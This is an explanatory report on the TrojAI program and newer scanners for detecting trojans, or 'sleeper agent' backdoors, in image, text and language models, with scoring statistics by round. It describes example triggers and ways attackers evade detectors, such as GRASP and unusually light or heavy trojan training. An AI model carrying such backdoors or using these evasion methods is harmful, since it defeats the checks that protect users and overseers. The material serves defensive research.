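The first image rounds each gave performers about 1,000 training models, and the sentiment round of March 2021 gave them 1,656. With so many labeled examples, a team can train an ordinary classifier to distinguish clean models from trojaned ones. Such a detector may learn the habits of the people who built the models, and it is little help to a buyer who has one suspect model and nothing to compare it with.

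The test team therefore released fewer training models. The next sentiment round, in April 2021, had 48 training models and 480 test models. The number did not fall steadily, and a network traffic round in March 2024 still had 384 training models. But Reese and colleagues write that by the end, performers in some rounds received just one clean model and one trojaned model. The idea was that a general detector should need only one example of each to adjust to a new type of model.

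Performers had even less to work with in the April 2024 language model round. Reese and colleagues list 12 training models, but NIST describes two, both trojaned. One was trained with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, and the other with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources and trains a small set of additional weights. NIST referred performers to Hugging Face for clean models.

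### From the log score to ROC-AUC

At first, the program ranked detectors by the log score, under which one overconfident mistake could outweigh 99 correct answers. Suppose a detector examines 50 trojaned and 50 clean models and gets 99 of them exactly right, with probabilities of 1 and 0. If it assigns the last clean model a 0.9 probability of having a trojan, its average score is 0.023, which is excellent. If it assigns a probability of 1, its average score is infinite, and it ranks below a program that assigns 0.5 to every model.

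A buyer would reject the clean model in both cases, so the difference has little to do with how useful the detector is. The difference is also easy to avoid. If the detector's output stays between 0.01 and 0.99, the penalty for the same mistake is 4.6, and the average is 0.056.

ROC-AUC changes little whether a clean model is wrongly scored 0.9 or 1.0. It compares each trojaned model with each clean one, which gives 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs. If the clean model scores 0.9, every trojaned model still scores higher than every clean one, and the ROC-AUC is 1.0. If it scores 1.0, it ties with all 50 trojaned models. Each tie counts as half, so the ROC-AUC falls only to 0.99.

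In the first round's holdout test, one detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.895 but missed the log score target. The program switched to ROC-AUC partly to avoid this problem.

ROC-AUC is still unreliable when there are few models to rank. The 12 test models in the April 2024 round form only 36 pairs of one trojaned and one clean model, so misordering one pair lowers the score by almost 0.03. On a test that small, a detector guessing at random will score above 0.8 about one time in twenty.

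## How TrojAI's detectors work and how they scored

TrojAI's performers examined suspect models in two main ways. Weight analysis looks for signs of tampering in the parameters without running the model. Trigger inversion runs the model many times to find a change to the input that acts as a trigger. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the more successful, especially once the models grew larger. However, weight analysis usually needed much less computation and scored higher in some rounds.

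### Summary statistics of the weights

Planting a trojan changes a model's weights, but usually too little to notice in any single weight. A detector can learn what the changes look like from labeled examples. The International Computer Science Institute's detector computes statistics for each layer, or for parts of a layer. These include the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of the weights, and measures of how lopsided their distribution is and how many extreme values it has. A standard classifier then learns which combinations of these statistics are associated with trojans.

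The detector also uses singular values, which describe a layer as a whole. A layer's weights form a matrix that turns one list of numbers into another, stretching or shrinking inputs by different factors in different directions. The singular values are these factors. For example, a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) triples the first number and leaves the second unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. If a trojan makes a layer unusually sensitive to one pattern, one of the layer's singular values may be unusually large.

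Another advantage of singular values is that they don't depend on the order of the neurons. An attacker can reorder the neurons in a hidden layer, and rearrange their connections to match, without changing any of the model's outputs. Swapping the two rows in the example gives (0, 1) and (3, 0), and the singular values are still 3 and 1.

The institute's team found that this kind of detector became less accurate as models grew, with the dataset and type of trigger held fixed. A large network can carry a trojan in many tiny weight changes, while a small one needs bigger changes to fewer weights. The team was cautious about the trend, partly because a larger model also gives the classifier more statistics to process, so the classifier needs more training examples.

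SRI International tried replacing the hand-picked statistics with a network that learns its own from the raw weights. The network gives the same answer whatever order the neurons are in. On the PDF malware models, it raised the ROC-AUC from 0.67 to 0.80. SRI tested it only on that round's small models because the computation for ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights would not fit in 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. SRI reached 0.91 on the same round by using gradients, which show how the weights would shift in response to inputs carrying candidate triggers.

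### A linear classifier on the raw weights

A simpler method treats every weight as a separate feature. It flattens the model into one long list of weights, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, and computes the probability of a trojan as

*p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*a*₁*w*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*w*ₙ + *b*)).

Training on labeled models sets the coefficients *a* and *b* so that *p* is close to 1 for trojaned models and close to 0 for clean ones.

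With millions of weights and only a few hundred models, such a classifier could fit its training examples perfectly by chance. The performers therefore kept only the 25 most informative tensors (blocks of weights, such as one layer's) and then the 1,000 most informative weights within them. They ranked weights by how far each one's ROC-AUC was from 0.5 when used alone. A weight with a ROC-AUC of 0.2 is as useful as one with 0.8, because the classifier can give it a negative coefficient. The performers also rescaled the weights and subtracted those of a reference model.

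On the image classifiers of September 2022, this method had a ROC-AUC of 0.99, ahead of the next best method's 0.96. On the object detectors of February 2023, it scored 0.52, about the same as guessing, while another method scored 0.93. The object detectors had three different designs and came from several datasets, with only 121 available for training, so there was probably too little consistent pattern for a linear rule to find.

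The method assumes that the weight at a given position has the same function in every model. This is roughly true of models fine-tuned from the same base, but not of models trained independently. Suppose three neurons in one network have weights of 0.2, 0.9 and −0.4, and an equivalent network has the same neurons in the order 0.9, −0.4, 0.2. The networks look very different when compared position by position, but sorting each list from lowest to highest gives −0.4, 0.2, 0.9 for both.

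The performers tested sorting on TrojAI models that started from public weights and on models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate competition whose models started from random weights. The table shows the ROC-AUC for each group.

| Models | Starting point | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Random weights | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | Random weights | 0.71 | 1.00 |
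| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | Random weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, vision transformer | Random weights | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI images, MobileNet design | Public model | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI images, ResNet design | Public model | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI images, vision transformer | Public model | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting discards each weight's position, which is useful when the models share a base. Suppose a trojan changes one weight from 0.50 to 0.56 and another from 0.56 to 0.50. Subtracting the base model reveals both changes, but the sorted list stays the same. It is unclear how much sorting hurts detection in such cases, because Reese and colleagues also list a ROC-AUC of 0.99 for the sorted version on the whole September 2022 round.

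In another experiment, the performers trained 400 networks from scratch to recognize pictures of clothing. With sorting, 20 labeled models were enough for a ROC-AUC above 0.95. The score reached 0.99 even in a test where the trojaned models had a different kind of trigger from the trojaned models in the training set.

### An outlier in the final layer

The classifiers described so far need labeled models that resemble the suspect one. Researchers at the University of California San Diego devised a test that can work with the suspect model alone. It uses the last layer of an image classifier, which has one row of weights for each class. To score a class, the model multiplies the value of each feature it has found in the image by the corresponding weight in that class's row, then adds the results. In most common designs, the feature values cannot be negative.

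A universal trigger sends every input to the same target class. Stop signs and yield signs keep their own features when the trigger is added, but the target class must score highest for both. The target class's row of weights must therefore respond to a much wider range of features than the other rows. Training builds up positive weights across that row, and their sum becomes unusually large.

The team adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q test, which checks a small sample for a single outlier. Q is the gap between the suspicious value and its nearest neighbor, divided by the range of the whole sample. If five classes had row sums of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 3.0, the gap would be 1.7 and the range 2.0, so Q would be 0.85. For five values drawn from a bell curve, Q exceeds 0.71 only about 5 percent of the time, so the fifth class looks suspicious. But row sums vary naturally between designs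 and datasets, so the cutoff is more reliable if the user can set it with models known to be clean or trojaned.

The test is much less likely to catch a trigger that affects only one class. If a trigger turns only stop signs into speed limit signs, the speed limit row has to respond to the features of stop signs and speed limit signs, but it doesn't have to respond to those of every other sign.

TrojAI's researchers at Indiana University Bloomington gave a more general reason why broad triggers are easier to find. They measured the distance between the ordinary task and the task that a trojaned model has learned, on a scale from 0 to 1, and proved upper and lower bounds on it. When the trigger hardly ever occurs in normal use, the two bounds nearly meet, at

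distance ≈ β*P*/(1 + β*P*).

*P* is the share of inputs on which the trigger is meant to work. β is the weight the trojaned task gives to inputs with the trigger, relative to the same inputs without it. When β is 1, the distance is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, if the trigger is meant to work on a tenth of inputs, and 0.5 if it is meant to work on all of them.

### Reconstructing a trigger in an image

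Trigger inversion uses the same gradients that an attacker uses to make an adversarial patch. The detector looks for one small change that moves many different images into the same class. It describes a candidate trigger with a mask *m* and a pattern *p*. The mask has a value for each pixel, from 0 (leave the image alone) to 1 (replace it completely), and the pattern holds the replacement colors. An image *x* with the trigger on it becomes

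*x′* = (1 − *m*)*x* + *mp*.

The detector then looks for the mask and pattern that minimize

average of *L*(*f*(*x′*), *t*) + λ × (sum of *m*).

Here *f* is the suspect model, *t* is a possible target class and *L* is an error that is small when the model answers *t*. The second term is a penalty on size, and λ sets how much each covered pixel costs. Without it, the search could simply paste a picture of a speed limit sign over every image. A basic version of the search has five steps:

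1. Choose a target class and start with a random mask and pattern.
2. Apply them to a batch of clean images and run the model.
3. Calculate how each mask value and color affects the total, and change each one slightly in the direction that lowers it.
4. Repeat until nearly all the images get the target answer and the mask stops shrinking.
5. Do the same for every other class and compare the masks.

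Neural Cleanse, an influential early method, compared the sizes of the final masks for each class. If the masks for five classes cover 410, 380, 450, 395 and 22 pixels, far fewer pixels have to change to push images into the fifth class than into any other, which suggests that someone planted a trojan.

Running a full trigger search for every class is slow. K-Arm, from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, works on one class at a time and favors classes whose triggers are already small or are shrinking quickly. It makes some of its choices at random so that a slow start doesn't rule out the right class. In one TrojAI model, the real target's trigger was still larger than many others in the fifth round, but it eventually stood out. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62 to 99 percent compared with Neural Cleanse and another well-known earlier method.

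The size penalty is the same for 22 pixels scattered across an image as for a 22-pixel sticker. SRI's TopoTrigger adds a penalty on the number of separate pieces, which would be 22 for the scattered pixels and one for the sticker. It also searches several times and favors candidates that differ from one another, because the attacker's chosen class is unknown. A separate classifier then evaluates the candidates by their shape, color and effect on the model's answers. This last step still needs labeled models, and TopoTrigger's accuracy rose by about 10 percent with every tenfold increase in their number.

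Neither penalty suits a filter that changes the whole image. UNICORN, another of the program's methods, also searches for a way to transform the image into a different representation, where a change spread over every pixel can become compact. In tests against eight kinds of attack, the triggers it reconstructed worked 95.6 percent of the time on average.

Sometimes the search finds a patch that exploits a genuine difference between two classes. The Purdue team's Ex-Ray is designed to screen out these patches. Reese and colleagues illustrate the idea with two people, Alex and Brian, who differ only in their noses, so swapping the noses in their pictures turns each into the other. Ex-Ray finds the smallest set of internal features that has this effect when swapped between two classes. If a candidate trigger works through mostly the same features, Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. Adding this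 step improved one existing scanner's accuracy by 17 to 41 percent.

Object detectors take longer to search because the trigger may affect any of many boxes. TrojAI allowed ten minutes per model in its first object detection round, but several existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours. The Purdue team's ODSCAN takes a few hundred seconds. It first tries to change all the boxes at once, then concentrates on those moving most clearly toward the target class. It also saves time by considering only polygon-shaped patches, which works partly because TrojAI's test team used polygons as triggers.

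### Searching for words

With text, gradients do not directly show which word to try next. PICCOLO, also from the Purdue team, therefore replaces an unknown word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary were only "cat", "tree" and "mercury", the list might start at 0.33 for each and end at 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. At each step, the model receives a blend of the three words' numerical representations in those proportions. Unlike words, the proportions can change gradually, so the search can follow a gradient.

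The search often fails to recover the exact trigger, especially when the trigger is a phrase of unknown length. PICCOLO therefore takes the most probable words it finds and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the presence of any of them, even if they don't change its answer. Trojaned models tend to be this sensitive to a few words in their triggers. In tests that included 3,839 models, mostly from three TrojAI rounds, PICCOLO's ROC-AUC was around 0.9. It ranked first in the rounds of April and May 2021.

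A blend can also set off a trojan when no single word in it would. DBS, from the same team, deals with this by adjusting a "temperature" that controls how evenly the search spreads its probabilities. If three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent. At a temperature of 0.25, the first word gets 98 percent. DBS starts at a higher temperature and lowers it as the search narrows, because starting low would trap the search on an early guess.

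Some trojans activate only when one trigger appears in an image and another in the accompanying text, so searching for either trigger alone fails. SRI's TIJO searches for both together. On a public collection of models that answer questions about pictures, it raised the ROC-AUC for detecting such trojans from 0.6 to 0.92.

### Detecting a trojan from the model's reactions

Some detectors run the model without reconstructing a trigger. For the agents in TrojAI's lava rounds, SRI calculated how small changes in each part of the agent's view would affect its next action and its estimate of future reward. In a clean agent, lava ahead counts against moving forward. In one trojaned agent that SRI describes, nothing in the view counted against walking into the lava, even though no trigger was present.

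SRI trained a classifier on these reactions. It reached a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in the first lava round. The second round used a different trigger, and the classifier still scored 0.98 without retuning.

Boston University used a related method on the PDF malware models. It measured how much each input feature contributed to the model's decision, then trained a classifier to recognize unusual patterns in those contributions. The classifier had a ROC-AUC of up to 0.99. The method depends on the trojan giving certain features too much influence. Reese and colleagues caution that it may not suit object detection, where triggers usually leave no such clear sign.

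### Searching for the reply of a language model

BAIT, the Purdue team's entry for the April 2024 round, searches for the attacker's intended reply because a language model has too many possible trigger phrases to search directly. One such reply in the team's experiments was "Michael! He is the best!" Training a model to give this reply after a trigger also makes each word of the reply more likely to follow the words before it. If BAIT gives the model an ordinary question and "Michael" as the first word of the answer, the model may complete the reply without the trigger.

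The basic procedure is:

1. Take several ordinary questions and add the same word to the start of each answer.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next word over all the questions, and add the most probable word.
3. Continue in this way to build up a reply.
4. Repeat with every word in the vocabulary as the starting point, and flag the model if any reply remains highly probable throughout.

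In a clean model, the next word normally depends on the question. After "The", a question about France might lead to "capital" and one about cooking to "sauce", so no word has a high average probability across questions. In a trojaned model, the same continuation can follow the first word of the attacker's reply whatever the question. The Purdue team proved that, under certain assumptions about the training, the rest of the reply must keep a high average probability. The averages are imprecise with only a few questions, so BAIT follows several possible words at each step and drops replies that look unpromising.

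The team tested BAIT on 125 models, about half of them trojaned. Twelve of the models came from TrojAI, and three were closed models that the team had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five methods that searched for the trigger and the reply together. BAIT scored 1.00 in the TrojAI round, and scored 1.00 again on the first attempt after the test team revised the round.

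SRI also scored 1.00, with a measure of memorization. For a phrase that begins with *x* and ends with *y*, the score is

*P*(*x*, *y*) log [*P*(*x*, *y*)/(*P*(*x*)*P*(*y*))].

*P*(*x*, *y*) is the probability that the model produces the whole phrase, and *P*(*x*) and *P*(*y*) are the probabilities of its parts. The score is high when the model is fairly likely to produce the phrase and the beginning makes the ending much more likely. A trigger such as "mercury laboratory thermometer", which the model had learned along with the reply, meets both conditions.

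The round had only 12 test models, but a detector that guessed at random would have a 1 in 924 chance of ranking them all correctly. BAIT and SRI's score clearly worked on these models, which gave a fixed reply to an exact phrase.

Detectors did much worse in the October 2024 round, which used models that NIST had trained to follow instructions. On a test set of 136 models, every submitted detector had a ROC-AUC below 0.6 and a log score above 1.0, which is worse than guessing. The test team considered the scores too poor to analyze what had made the models difficult. A likely reason for the low scores is that the trojans no longer produced a fixed reply. BAIT needs the same words to follow every question, but these trojans produced an advertisement that varied with the question.

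### Scores by round

The table shows the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each approach. The middle column includes detectors that measure a model's responses without reconstructing a trigger. A dash marks a missing score.

| Round | Trigger inversion and related tests | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020, traffic signs | 0.91 | — |
| August 2020, traffic signs | 0.91 | — |
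| December 2020, traffic signs | 0.92 | — |
| February 2021, traffic signs | 0.93 | — |
| March 2021, sentiment | 0.95 | — |
| April 2021, sentiment | 0.94 | — |
| May 2021, labeling names | 0.92 | — |
| September 2021, question answering | 0.92 | — |
| January 2022, three text tasks | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| August 2022, object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022, image classification | 0.86 | 0.99 |
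| December 2022, PDF malware | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2023, object detection | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| July 2023, agents and lava | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| August 2023, question answering | — | 0.97 |
| August 2023, agents and random lava | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| November 2023, Android malware | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2024, network traffic | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| April 2024, language models | 1.00 | — |
| October 2024, language models | All submissions below 0.6 | — |

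The rise from 0.91 to 0.93 over the first four rounds is too small to show improvement by itself. With 100 test models, as in June 2020, a score of 0.91 has a margin of error of about 0.06. But the later rounds had more classes and more complicated triggers, so detectors probably had to improve to keep the score steady.

These are also the best results from several teams, and others did much worse. In February 2021, SRI's trigger inversion scored 0.93 and Indiana University's scored 0.61. In the January 2022 text round, three teams' methods scored 0.92, 0.85 and 0.75. A buyer with a new type of model would not know in advance which detector to trust.

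Both approaches scored nearly perfectly on malware models for PDF files and Android apps, but only about 0.7 on network traffic models. When the test team repeated the network traffic round in March 2024, the three best detectors averaged 0.81. In August 2024, the best detectors averaged 0.72 on models that identify disguised programs.

Researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory took each team's best submission and trained another program to merge their outputs. The merged detector had a better log score than the best single submission in 10 of 11 early rounds. In February 2021, the merged detector scored 0.228 and the best single submission scored 0.322 (lower is better). The comparison favors the merged detector somewhat, because the researchers trained it on part of the test set before scoring it on the rest.

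### What each approach costs and what it can show

Weight analysis is usually fast. The International Computer Science Institute's detector took about ten minutes to evaluate all the models in the PDF malware round. It took 34 hours to evaluate the object-detection models of February 2023, mainly because the team extracted many more statistics from them. It takes more work to build the varied collection of clean and trojaned models that the classifier must first learn from.

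Trigger inversion can take minutes or hours per model, usually needs some clean inputs, and has to be adapted to each new kind of input. Its basic forms assume that the trigger is small and consistent, and several triggers with the same target can interfere with the search.

The two approaches also give a buyer different evidence. A weight classifier gives only a probability that the model has a trojan, without showing what the trojan does. Trigger inversion gives a candidate trigger that the buyer can try on new inputs. If a small yellow square makes the model classify 98 percent of stop signs as speed limit signs, the buyer has good reason to reject the model, whoever caused the fault.

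ODSCAN's reconstructed triggers often worked on only 50 to 70 percent of inputs. Patches that exploit ordinary weaknesses in clean models can work on more than 50 percent, so a trigger's success rate is often weak evidence of a trojan. ODSCAN therefore also uses the model's confidence in each altered box.

An attacker who knows about these detectors can try to avoid both. The attacker can change the weights so that their statistics resemble those of a clean model. The Indiana researchers also built an attack called GRASP, which changes how a model responds near its trigger so that a gradient search no longer finds the trigger. In their experiments, GRASP evaded gradient-based detection and the trojan still worked.

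One performer team suggested screening large numbers of models quickly with weight analysis, then investigating the suspicious ones with trigger inversion. This would save time, but any trojan that weight analysis missed would go undetected. Kristopher Reese, the program manager, told AFCEA that the program was looking at how its methods might work together, and hoped they would eventually lead to commercial antivirus software for AI models.

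### Newer scanners for language models

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research on a scanner for language models with public weights. The scanner looks for "sleeper agents", a common name for language models with trojans. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, it works because poisoned models memorize some of their training data, which can include the trigger, and because their internal activity changes in recognizable ways when the trigger appears. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the scanner checks for three such signs in all.

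The scanner runs the model but does not retrain it, and the user does not need to know the trigger or the harmful behavior in advance. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), among models with fixed replies, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned ones and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 20 percent.

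Microsoft also tested the scanner on six models that, when triggered, wrote insecure code whose exact wording varied. It reconstructed a working trigger for most of them. This result is more encouraging than TrojAI's October 2024 round, but six models are too few to show whether varied replies are still a serious obstacle. The evaluated models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that the scanner cannot certify a much larger model as safe.

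Other methods try to detect a trojan when it activates. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a monitor that checks whether the meaning of a model's answers has drifted from normal and whether its answers to a set of control questions have changed. In a test on only one trojaned model, the monitor was right 92.5 percent of the time and raised no false alarms, so all its errors were harmful answers it missed.

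*Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. In controlled tests on sleeper agents, the probes detected when a model was about to misbehave with a ROC-AUC above 0.99, even when their training examples did not include the trigger. Such a probe could protect someone already using a model, but it does not identify the trigger for a buyer beforehand.

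The trigger may look ordinary, so a scanner that looks for strange words could miss it. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), which compares tools for finding trojans in a model's internal activity, gives the example of a model that turns harmful when its instructions mention a particular year.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that can find what a trigger is about without finding the trigger. One test model repeated a hostile sentence whenever a prompt began with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method's top group of suspicious prompts included "you are now deployed", but no prompt in the group set off the trojan.

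Another model stopped following its safety rules when a request appeared between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method pointed to role-play as an old-fashioned character, again without setting off the trojan. An analyst could use such a lead to decide what to test next, but would still have to find the exact wording to demonstrate the harmful behavior.

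## Why high detection scores did not carry over

In TrojAI's April 2024 round on large language models, the Purdue team and SRI both scored a perfect 1.00. This seems to conflict with the summary of the final report by Reese and colleagues, which says that these models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

The April round was unusually easy. It had only 12 test models, the trojans responded to fixed phrases, and the triggers worked more than 95 percent of the time. The summary is about subtler attacks, such as those triggered by an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. Both conclusions can therefore be true. But TrojAI never ran a detection round on language models with such triggers, so its evidence for "obsolete" is indirect. The closest was the October 2024 round, where the trojans' replies varied and every detector scored below 0.6.

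### Weaker trojans

For most rounds, the test team discarded models whose triggers did not work reliably. It later tested detectors on models with less reliable triggers. Four detectors that had previously scored perfectly got widely varying scores on 12 language models with weaker trojans, and the worst score was close to chance. Weaker trojans made much less difference in an earlier question-answering round, where the median drop in ROC-AUC was under 0.05.

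With 12 models, chance can move a score by 0.1 or more, so the order of the four detectors means little, but chance is less likely to explain a fall from a perfect score to near guessing. A likely explanation is that both winning methods relied on the model having learned a phrase thoroughly. BAIT depends on the attacker's reply staying highly probable from one word to the next, and SRI's score depends on the model having memorized the phrase.

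A weak trojan may be enough for an attacker. If a trigger works 30 percent of the time and the attacker can try ten times, the attacker has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once, provided the attempts are independent.

Other researchers have found that detection depends on how the attacker trains the trojan. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) points out that standard tests use trojans trained with typical settings. An attacker can train unusually lightly or heavily by changing the share of poisoned data, the number of passes through the training data (epochs) or the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). On one dataset, this cut a detector's accuracy from 100 percent to 0.

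*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) studies a related task, detecting triggered inputs as they arrive. Its experiments tested language models after 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 training examples as they learned a trojan. Once a model had learned a simple trigger well, methods based on its internal activity scored above 0.94. With a more complex trigger, two of those methods did little better than chance even after the model had learned it. All the standard methods did worse on another model, which was trained to make its internal activity look the same with and without the trigger.

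### Detectors fitted to one round

To see whether detectors worked on models from other rounds, the test team also ran every detector from the traffic sign rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 on the models from all three. The task was the same in each round, but the triggers and the training of the models changed.

Most detectors that did well in their own round did poorly in the others. The Purdue team made the most progress. Its February 2021 detectors also did well on the August 2020 models and reasonably well on those from December. Some of its December detectors still worked on the August models, but all of them did poorly on the February ones. No team's detectors did well on a later round than their own. A buyer faces the same problem when attackers change their methods.

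Because the comparison used the log score, some detectors may have ranked the unfamiliar models better than their scores suggest.

A detector can also memorize its training models. In February 2021, the Purdue team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the published training models but poorly on the secret ones. The fifth did worse on the training models but better on the secret ones, and met the program's target. Reese and colleagues take this as a sign that the team had reduced overfitting.

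The detectors overfit to the training models. Teams could also have overfit to the secret test set by submitting repeatedly, but the teams examined did not score significantly better on it than on the holdout set.

However, teams could improve a log score without detecting trojans any better. In the PDF malware round of December 2022, one team restricted its detector to two probabilities, 0 and 0.92. This gave it the round's best log score, 0.147, with a ROC-AUC of 0.958. Another of the team's submissions used a fuller range of probabilities and had the round's best ROC-AUC, 0.992, but a much worse log score, 0.244.

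The test team also could not run older detectors on the image classifiers of September 2022, because changes in PyTorch, the underlying software library, prevented the models from loading. Moving a method to a new kind of model, such as from images to text, took the teams a lot of further work.

### Which models the detectors got wrong

An average score can hide a type of trojan that detectors usually miss. To look for such gaps, the test team recorded which models the better detectors from each round classified correctly, using a cutoff of 0.5. It then trained a decision tree for each detector to predict these results from the models' settings, such as trigger type and learning rate. The trees showed which settings mattered most to whether a detector was right.

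The table gives some of the largest differences. Each percentage is the share of correct decisions, averaged over the selected detectors.

| Round | Easier models | Correct | Harder models | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021, labeling names | All others | 90% | One kind of single-word trigger | 47% |
| January 2022, three text tasks | All others | 86% | Phrase triggers in models that label names | 32% |
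| August 2022, object detection | Trained for under 4 epochs | 94% | Trained for 4 or more epochs | 75% |
| September 2022, image classification | More than 15 classes | 87% | Fewer than 15 classes | 76% |
| August 2023, question answering | MobileBERT design | 94% | TinyRoBERTa design | 74% |

In the January 2022 results, the 25 selected detectors had an average ROC-AUC of 0.88 but missed about two-thirds of the trojans with this kind of phrase trigger. An attacker who knew this would use such a phrase. However, the two-thirds figure is based on only about 17 models, each counted once for every detector that examined it.

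The model's design and the source of its training data usually had little effect on detectors, so the last row of the table is an exception. Training settings mattered more often, but not in a consistent direction. A low learning rate made trojans harder to detect in the object-detection models of August 2022, while a high one made detection harder in the August 2024 round on disguised programs. Detectors did worse on less accurate models in February 2021, but on more accurate ones in September 2022. A buyer therefore can't use these results to predict which models a detector will classify correctly.

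The inconsistency may come partly from the small number of models. For February 2021, the team had around 300 models, while the settings it studied allowed about 900 million combinations. It also did not control some of the properties it analyzed, such as a model's final accuracy, which depends on other settings. The team left out both detection rounds on large language models, April's because it had too few models and October's because its scores were so poor.

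### The detector's own settings

A buyer who retrains a detector on a new set of models also has to choose its settings without knowing which suspect models contain trojans. The test team studied this problem using two of the best detectors, one from the International Computer Science Institute and one from the Purdue team. It varied one setting at a time, retrained the detector with 128 different values and ran each version on the same 119 models. Reese and colleagues call the 119 models object detectors, but the attack methods they list match those of the PDF malware round.

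Some settings hardly mattered for the institute's detector, which combines many small decision trees. When the team varied the minimum number of examples at the end of a branch, only 1 percent of the answers were wrong, and the errors all came from a distinct range of values that a user could avoid. But varying the learning rate made 10 percent of the answers wrong, and varying the number of features each tree could use made 21 percent wrong. For these two settings, the values that caused errors overlapped heavily with those that did not, so there was no clearly safe range.

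The Purdue detector was more stable. It got eight of the 119 models wrong (6.7 percent) whatever values the team chose for two of its settings. Varying its learning rate raised the error rate to 9.1 percent. These tests changed only one setting at a time, so they would miss errors that appear only when several settings change together.

### Combining teams' detectors

If detectors fail on different models, a buyer might do better by combining them. Suppose three detectors are each right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90 percent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 80 percent of the time.

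The test team tried two ways of merging detectors' outputs for the first nine rounds. One was a form of linear regression that can drop unhelpful detectors, and the other was a support vector machine, which can fit more complicated patterns. The team trained both on the detectors' outputs for the test models, then checked them on the holdout models. The table shows the log score (lower is better) of the best single detector and of the better merged one in each case.

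| Round | Single, test | Merged, test | Single, holdout | Merged, holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020, traffic signs | 0.303 | 0.189 | 0.225 | 0.221 |
| August 2020, traffic signs | 0.324 | 0.266 | 0.383 | 0.414 |
| December 2020, traffic signs | 0.299 | 0.165 | 0.293 | 0.171 |
| February 2021, traffic signs | 0.322 | 0.156 | 0.318 | 0.247 |
| March 2021, sentiment | 0.252 | 0.087 | 0.241 | 0.152 |
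| April 2021, sentiment | 0.255 | 0.166 | 0.296 | 0.337 |
| May 2021, labeling names | 0.297 | 0.180 | 0.322 | 0.188 |
| September 2021, question answering | 0.307 | 0.253 | 0.399 | 0.483 |
| January 2022, three text tasks | 0.326 | 0.304 | 0.391 | 0.487 |

Merging won all nine rounds on the test models, but those were the models it had learned from. On the holdout models it won five, one of them by a tiny margin. The table also makes merging look better than it was, because it shows only the better of the two methods. The regression scored 0.716 on the holdout models in August 2020, worse than answering 0.5 every time, and the support vector machine scored 0.701 in September 2021.

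One reason is that the detectors were too similar. The average correlation between two detectors' answers ranged from 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the round and the set of models. Many were successive versions of one team's software, so merging them added little new information and gave the combined detector more ways to overfit.

A later study got better results by combining detectors with a random forest, which averages many decision trees that each see a different sample of the data. For December 2020, the test team selected five detectors from three teams, and a forest of these scored 0.149 on the holdout models (lower is better), almost the same as all 17 eligible detectors. Forests built from one team's detectors scored between 0.233 and 0.380. For April 2021, a forest of all seven eligible detectors scored 0.203, compared with 0.296 for the best single detector and 0.337 for the better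 of the earlier merging methods.

This supports IARPA's decision to pay several teams, since their detectors had different strengths. But the study covered only two rounds and trained its forests on hundreds of labeled models from the same round. It did not test whether a combined detector would work on a later round, where the individual detectors had failed.

### Natural trojans in image and text classifiers

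Some false alarms may come from real weaknesses in clean models. If most of a classifier's training pictures of cows have grass in the background, it may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Adding a patch of grass to pictures of other animals could then make the classifier label them as cows, much as a planted trigger would, and a detector might flag the model. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans, although part of their report uses the term "natural vulnerabilities" instead because nobody intended them.

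To find models that might have one, researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misclassified. In the first 12 rounds, 126 of the 1,730 clean models (7 percent) were candidates. The share was 4 to 14 percent in nine rounds and 3 percent or less in the other three.

These figures do not measure how common natural trojans are. The researchers selected models that had caused false alarms, without checking that the models had an exploitable weakness. Some may not have been clean, since the largest group, 36 models, came from the March 2021 sentiment round, and Reese and colleagues mention elsewhere that some of that round's supposedly clean models had trojans.

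The candidates tended to have stronger adversarial training than other clean models. The 2019 call had proposed such training as a precaution against false positives, but Reese and colleagues write that its purpose was to help the models converge. The pattern did not appear in every round, and the researchers did not establish that adversarial training caused the errors. Half of the March 2021 candidates were also trained on Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets used. Those reviews may have given the models unusual weaknesses, or the detectors may just have had too little exposure to models trained on them.

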